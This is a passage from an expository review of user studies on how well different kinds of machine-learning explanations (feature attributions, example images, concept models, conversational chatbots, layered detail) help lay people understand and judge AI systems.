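| When people rated their understanding | With a researcher (40) | Alone (107) |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions with no explanation | Not asked | 4.33 |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
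| After writing down how the model works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After taking a test | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The explanations raised people's ratings, but their test scores suggest they learned little about the model as a whole. In six questions, they picked the model's prediction from five ranges, and in two others they picked which of three borrowers had the highest or lowest risk. Someone who guessed would get about 1.9 of the eight right on average (6 × 1/5 + 2 × 1/3). People who took part with a researcher averaged 2.85, and those who took part alone averaged 2.66.

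The task was difficult because the model combined the votes of 100 decision trees, so the effect of one fact could depend on the others. If the rental model counted a missed payment twice as heavily against people who had never rented, Ana's attributions would still be two numbers that added up to her score. A reader couldn't tell from them that the payment would have counted for less if she had rented before. Someone who generalizes from a few such explanations can therefore reach a wrong conclusion even if each explanation is accurate.

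The experiment has two weaknesses. Nobody took the test without seeing the explanations, so we don't know whether the explanations improved people's predictions, only that they raised people's opinion of their own understanding. Also, people who took part alone lowered their ratings noticeably only after seeing their results, whereas in the original studies trying to write an explanation was enough. Lowering your rating after learning that you got three answers out of eight right is a sensible response to new information. People with a researcher present did lower their ratings after writing, perhaps because they spent longer on it, about 11 minutes compared with 7.

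In *See What I Mean?*, Labarta, Hoang and colleagues (2025) compared confidence with performance more directly. They asked 455 people to judge whether an image classifier had identified pictures correctly. Each picture came with a heatmap, a kind of feature attribution that colors the parts of the image that most influenced the classifier's output. People were right 51.4% of the time, barely better than chance, but their average confidence was 73%. More than half said they had at least intermediate experience with explanations of AI.

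The task may be part of the problem because a heatmap shows where the classifier found its evidence, and a classifier can use the right part of a picture and still name the wrong animal. The researchers also had no group that saw pictures without heatmaps, so the heatmaps may not have caused the overconfidence. But the results do show that confidence tracks performance poorly. The 78 participants who reported color blindness or other vision problems were less confident than the rest and found the task harder, yet they were about as accurate. A company that asked only how people felt would have concluded that these participants understood the heatmaps less well.

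Chatbots give another kind of explanation, usually a few sentences in support of their answer. These sentences can be useful, but they are an argument for the answer rather than a record of the calculation that produced it. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers and colleagues (2025) found that people who read such explanations generally overestimated how likely the answers were to be right. People were also more confident when the explanation was longer, even when the extra length did not make the answer more accurate.

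Someone who knows little about a subject soon runs out of things to say, so the length of a person's explanation is often a reasonable clue to how much they know. It is a poor clue with a language model, which can write a long explanation of a wrong answer as easily as of a right one. If Ana's agency had a chatbot write her a full page about her refusal, she might feel that the agency had considered her case carefully, although the page would still rest on two facts about her.

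The agency could find out what Ana learned from the page by asking her whether it would have approved her without the missed payment. The correct answer is no, because her probability would have been 0.27. She could get this right without seeing a coefficient if the page had told her what she needed to know. Asking her whether the page was clear would not show what she had learned.

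## Which ways of explaining a machine-learning system help lay people?

An explanation helps if people can use it, for example to describe how a system works, notice a wrong output or pick the better of two systems. Several kinds have helped people without technical training, though usually modestly and on a narrow task. All of them leave something out, so the writer has to decide how much to include.

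### The whole truth or nothing but the truth

In *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013) distinguished between explanations that are untrue of the system and explanations that leave part of it out. Suppose a music service recommends any song that has at least two of three features: loud, fast and easy to dance to. "We pick songs that are loud and fast" is true but incomplete, because the service also picks quiet songs that are fast and easy to dance to. "We pick loud songs" is simpler but false, because the service rejects loud songs that are slow and hard to dance to.

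The researchers tested both qualities on 17 people with no background in computer science. Each person named five artists and listened to up to eight songs that a working recommender had chosen for them. The recommender found 15 people with similar taste among about 200,000 listeners and used their habits to choose artists. Then 100 decision trees voted on which songs by those artists the person would like. Each participant received printed explanations in one of four versions.

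| Version | How it explained the choice of song | What else it covered |
|---|---|---|
| Truthful and complete | A sample of the actual trees | All 15 similar listeners, the recommender's confidence and an overview of the whole process |
| Medium on both | One tree trained to imitate the 100 | 10 similar listeners and the recommender's confidence |
| Truthful but incomplete | A sample of the actual trees | 5 similar listeners |
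| Complete but less truthful | A rule with one feature, trained to imitate the 100 trees | The same as the truthful and complete version |

After each song, a researcher asked participants why the recommender had picked it. Participants scored higher, on a scale from 0 to 10, the more their correct statements outnumbered their incorrect ones. Readers of the truthful and complete version of the explanation had three of the four best scores, while readers of the truthful but incomplete version had some of the worst. Most readers of the medium version scored near the bottom, although Kulesza and colleagues had expected that version to do best.

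Completeness seemed to matter more than truthfulness. People who saw the two most complete versions correctly named an average of 5.5 of the features that the recommender used, compared with 4.3 for the others, and named fewer wrong ones. Truthfulness made almost no difference to these counts and may have had a drawback. People who saw the actual trees spent so much attention on them that they looked at the overview only about half as often as those who saw the one-feature rule.

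With only four or five people per version, these differences could be due to chance. The result also doesn't mean that an explanation can safely be false. Readers of the version with the one-feature rule gave the three lowest trust ratings. One of them couldn't understand why the explanation kept going back to loudness and never mentioned energy. In the study, a researcher sat beside the readers and asked questions, but at home they might have stopped reading.

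Every participant had a full list of the information the recommender used, yet each assumed at some point that it also used something else, such as the singer's tone of voice. After reading the list several times, one woman still asked whether the recommender used the lyrics. People notice voices and lyrics when they choose music, so the participants were probably projecting their own habits onto the recommender, much as people do with chatbots.

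### Typical examples from the training data

A developer can also explain a system by showing people examples from the data it learned from. Ford and Keane (2025), in *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, tested this on 98 English speakers, using handwritten digits in Kannada, an Indian script. For each digit, people saw the label that a neural network had given it and three training images with the same label. They then judged whether the network was right. The network had mislabeled about half of the 36 digits.

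The usual method shows the training images that the network treats as most similar to the new one. If the network mistakes a badly written 4 for a 5, this method may turn up badly written 5s that look much the same, so the mistake seems reasonable. Ford and Keane's method shows typical 5s instead, in three steps:

1. It uses feature attribution to find which parts of the image matter most for each digit.
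2. It builds a typical image of each digit by taking the median value of every pixel across the training images.
3. It picks the three training images that are closest to the typical image in the parts that matter.

People who saw typical examples judged 70% of the labels correctly and took about 13 seconds per digit, compared with 65% and 16 seconds for people who saw the most similar examples. The typical examples made people more doubtful of the wrong labels without making them doubt the right ones. However, people didn't rate the typical examples as more helpful.

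The gain was small, and the images were clean and simple. Nobody judged the labels without examples, so the experiment can't show how much either kind of example helped. Most systems people use are wrong much less than half the time, which makes their mistakes harder to spot. People learned whether a particular label was right, but little about how the network recognizes digits. The typical examples may even be less faithful to the network than the similar ones, because the method chooses them for being good 5s rather than for being processed by the network in much the same way as the new digit.

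### Concepts that people can check

Comparing shapes works for digits, but many decisions depend on facts that a person can name. Some networks, called concept models, first turn an image into concepts that people use, then work out an answer from those concepts alone. Suppose a blackjack player holds a ten and a seven, and the dealer shows a ten. The player should take no more cards. If a model misreads the seven as a two, it will count 12 and recommend another card. A beginner may not know that this is bad advice, but if the model also displays "your total: 12", the beginner can spot the error by adding up the cards.

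In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025), 104 lay people played blackjack with a model of this kind. One version recommended the best move 98.9% of the time in tests. The other did so 81.3% of the time, because the researchers had trained it on aces and sevens with a different design. In a first game without any model, people chose the best move 74.4% of the time. The table shows how often they chose it when they saw only the recommendation and when they also saw the concepts.

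| What people saw | With the accurate model | With the less accurate model |
|---|---|---|
| The recommended move | 84.6% | 78.1% |
| The recommended move and the concepts | 91.0% | 81.4% |

The concepts helped, but the evidence is not strong. Each group had about 13 people, and the difference barely passed the usual statistical threshold in a test for improvement only, not harm. Even when they could see the concepts, people with the accurate model would have done better by always following it.

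Other groups had sliders for changing the concepts, so they could correct a mistake or see what the model would recommend for a different hand. Using the sliders seemed to increase agreement between people and the model. When people changed a concept, they agreed with the model's first recommendation 77% of the time and with its last one 83% of the time. But they did not choose the best move reliably more often than other people.

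Furby and colleagues take agreement as a sign of trust, and conclude that the sliders can lead people to trust a model too much. But agreement could also have increased because people who already knew which move they wanted adjusted the sliders until the model recommended it. In either case, more agreement with the model does not mean better decisions. Correcting the concepts often failed to improve the model's own answers too. The researchers attribute this to the model weighting the concepts differently than people do. Only 29 of the 243 changes altered the recommended move.

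People with medical training used a similar model differently from lay people. Twelve doctors and trainees with experience in dermatology diagnosed ten skin images with a model that was right about seven of them. They agreed with its first answer 82% of the time when they left the concepts alone, but only 66% of the time when they used the sliders to change any. The doctors who examined the concepts seem to have relied on the model less, but they were about as accurate (78.6% for those who used the sliders and 78.0% for those who didn't). Furby and colleagues suggest that the doctors could treat the model as a second opinion, while lay people may have followed it when they were unsure.

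### Asking questions about an explanation

Unlike a printed explanation, a chatbot can respond when a reader misunderstands. In *Conversational Explanations*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied 60 people, mostly from fields unrelated to AI, who looked at explanations of how image classifiers had recognized objects. The explanations were heatmaps and similar feature attributions, made by four methods.

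To test understanding, the researchers showed people pictures that three classifiers had labeled identically. The classifiers' overall accuracy ranged from 56.5% to 84.1%, and people had to pick the most accurate one from the explanations alone. For example, a classifier that recognizes a bird by its beak and wings is probably more accurate than one that relies on the branch the bird is sitting on.

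People took this test twice. In between, a third of them studied an explanation by themselves for 15 minutes. Another third asked questions of LLaVA-1.5, a model that can discuss images. The rest talked to a version of LLaVA-1.5 that the researchers had trained further on conversations about explanations. The table shows the share of correct choices before and after. Guessing would give 33%.

| Attribution method | Studied alone | Talked to LLaVA-1.5 | Talked to the specially trained version |
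|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 36% → 32% | 36% → 44% | 36% → 52% |
| Grad-CAM | 80% → 84% | 76% → 84% | 80% → 92% |
| Integrated Gradients | 20% → 24% | 24% → 28% | 20% → 44% |
| SHAP | 44% → 48% | 48% → 60% | 48% → 80% |

Averaged over the four methods, people who talked to the specially trained version improved from 46% to 67%, while those who studied alone went from 45% to 47%. The type of explanation also mattered a lot, since people who studied Grad-CAM's heatmaps on their own did better than people who discussed any of the other three methods. Each figure comes from only five people, so the overall pattern is more reliable than any single row.

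Their questions showed what the explanations left unclear. Of 358 questions, 168 were about the explanation itself, such as what the colors meant, and 87 were about basic ideas, such as what a deep learning model is. A designer writing one text for everyone would have had to guess which of these a reader needed explained, and experts tend to guess badly.

The test was easier than real life because the researchers chose pictures where the more accurate classifiers had more sensible explanations. They acknowledge that such explanations don't always reflect how a classifier works. Someone who learned from this experiment to trust a sensible heatmap could be misled by a poor classifier that happened to produce one.

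The chatbot could mislead people too. When three annotators checked a sample of the specially trained version's answers, they rated between 13% and 20% as factually wrong, depending on the type of question. Yet after people talked to it, their average trust in the explanations rose from 4.1 to 5.0 on a seven-point scale. A current chatbot would probably make fewer mistakes, but a lay person would still have trouble noticing the ones it made.

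### Training a small model

People can also learn about machine learning by training a model themselves. *TofuML* (Kawabe, Fukuda and colleagues, 2025) describes a small cube on wheels that beginners can train to respond to sounds. The user places the cube on the part of a paper mat marked with an action, such as turning left, and records a sound for that action, perhaps a clap. After making several recordings for each action, the user presses a button to train the model. The cube then responds to a new sound by carrying out the action whose recordings match it best.

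Nineteen people compared the cube with a screen version that used the same model. On a scale from −2 for the screen to +2 for the cube, they rated the cube more enjoyable (1.26) and said it helped them learn more about AI (0.79). They found neither version clearly easier to use (−0.11).

Another 41 people tried the cube at a science museum, for about 18 minutes on average. Some discovered for themselves that extra recordings made it more accurate, or that a recording with gaps made it worse. Several came up with plausible uses for machine learning, such as judging the freshness of vegetables from photographs.

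They had more trouble seeing what the model had learned from their recordings. One visitor recorded "go" for moving forward and "come back" for moving backward, in the same voice. The model compares only how recordings sound, and these two sounded alike despite their opposite meanings. The cube doesn't show this, and Kawabe and colleagues acknowledge that it is "more of a black box" than the screen version because it has less room to display information.

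The researchers didn't test how well people understood machine learning afterward, or how accurate their models were. The visitors' comments suggest that they mostly learned that a system depends on its examples, which the teenagers whom Morales-Navarro and Kafai studied already knew. To convey how a system gets from examples to patterns, the cube would have to show which features of a sound it uses. Kawabe and colleagues consider adding such explanations but worry that this would make the cube too complicated for beginners.

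### Detail that readers can open when they want it

A designer may be able to offer both a simple explanation and a detailed one by layering them. The reader starts with a short version and can open more detail or return to the summary. Like concreteness fading, a layered explanation moves between versions of the same idea, but the reader decides when to move and in which direction.

*Making Abstraction Concrete* (Min, Hollan and colleagues, 2026) offers a theory of why this might help. It surveys 457 papers on interactive systems and describes a "gulf of abstraction" between how a person thinks about a task and how the system presents it. People may have to search the original for something a summary left out, or work out the main point themselves when the information is too detailed. The right level depends on the reader. Program code looks abstract to a beginner, for example, but a programmer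 can read it as a precise set of instructions.

They also argue that a single scale from brief to detailed can't capture how summaries differ. Two summaries of the same document can be equally short, though one gives its story and the other lists its sources. Similarly, an applicant who wants to contest a decision and one who wants to do better next time may need summaries that differ in content rather than in level of detail.

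A small experiment supports adding the layers. *How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?* (2026), a researcher's summary of the study, describes 32 people who read about the data behind a real-estate recommendation tool and then wrote a critique of the tool. The explanation was either short or detailed, and people saw it all at once or in steps.

People who received the detailed explanation in steps wrote the best critiques, and reported about as much mental effort as those who read a short one. People who saw the detailed explanation all at once did not consistently write better critiques than those who read a short one. However, people preferred the short versions. Only about eight people saw each version, and the summary doesn't give the size of the differences.

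Layered explanations help only if people open the layers. Participants in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), a study of an interface that points out manipulative tactics in chatbots' replies, found the information easier to understand in layers. One said that showing the same detail for every message would be "a lot". But participants engaged less with information that took more effort to reach, so designers can't assume that anyone has seen a warning in the third layer.

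Professionals may want more detail from the start. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), eight people who analyze sleep recordings for a living chose how much explanation they wanted from an AI tool. Six chose a medium amount, two a detailed explanation, and none a brief one. They already knew the subject and had to decide whether to accept the tool's results, so a short justification would have given them little to check.

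### Treating an explanation as a lesson

Most of these methods start with something a developer can produce, such as a list of features or a set of examples. Cortiñas-Lorenzo and Doherty (2023), in *Using Learning Theories to Evolve Human-Centered XAI*, propose starting with the learner. A designer would find out what people already know and why they might want to learn more, decide what they should be able to do afterward, and then test whether they can do it. Like diSessa, Cortiñas-Lorenzo and Doherty expect people to build new knowledge from what they already know.

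People sometimes learn more by working out an explanation than by receiving one, so a music service might ask listeners to guess why it chose a song before giving them the reason. In other cases, it may be enough to describe the system's limits or let people try different inputs, without explaining the algorithm.

The proposal is plausible, but the paper has no experiment to test it. Learning also takes effort, and many people skip explanations just as they skip privacy policies, so Cortiñas-Lorenzo and Doherty would use this approach only where the effort is worthwhile. They also warn that an explanation can teach a misleading pattern. For example, an accurate explanation of the classifier that relied on snow to identify wolves might teach people to do the same.

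### What the simpler version leaves out

The more a designer simplifies an account of a large model, the easier it is to follow and the less faithful it is to the model. In the music service example, songs can combine the three features in eight ways, and "we pick loud songs" gives the right answer for six of the eight.

Now suppose that a service uses 101 features, each with one vote, and that a song is equally likely to have or lack each of them. If we know only whether the song is loud, that feature decides the result when the other 100 votes split evenly, which happens about 8% of the time. The rest of the time, it agrees with the result half the time by chance. So we would predict the service's choice correctly with a probability of

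0.08 + 0.92 × 0.5 = 0.54

Even if we knew 51 of the 101 features and went with the majority of them, we would be right only about 75% of the time. In real models, a few features often matter far more than the rest, so a short explanation can be much more accurate. But a reader can't tell from the explanation which kind of model it describes.

Using the system may not reveal the problem either. A listener who believes that the service picks loud songs might notice when it recommends a quiet one, but never hears the loud songs it rejects and so can't notice that the rule is wrong about them. Unlike the listener, the developers can run the simple rule and the full model on thousands of songs and count how often they agree.

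People also have trouble recognizing what is wrong with an explanation. Participants in a study by Kulesza and colleagues could tell that something was wrong, but not whether information was false or missing. When they rated how truthful and how complete the explanations were, the two ratings differed by an average of only 1.5 points on a 21-point scale. Those given the complete but less truthful version rated it as slightly more truthful than complete.

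In *How people detect incomplete explanations*, Korman and Khemlani (2018) propose that people consider an explanation complete when they can build a single mental model of it. If so, a coherent explanation will seem complete whatever it leaves out. "We pick loud songs" is easy to picture, so it would not prompt a listener to ask about the other 100 features.

One remedy is to tell readers what an explanation doesn't cover. In *Explanation Navigator* (2026), people who read such a notice beside a chart of feature importance rated the explanation as less detailed than people who saw the chart alone did. When a chatbot also directed them to information that answered their question, the rating recovered, and they found this more useful than the notice alone. Designers who disclose gaps without helping readers fill them may therefore make an explanation seem worse than if they had left the gaps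 unmentioned.
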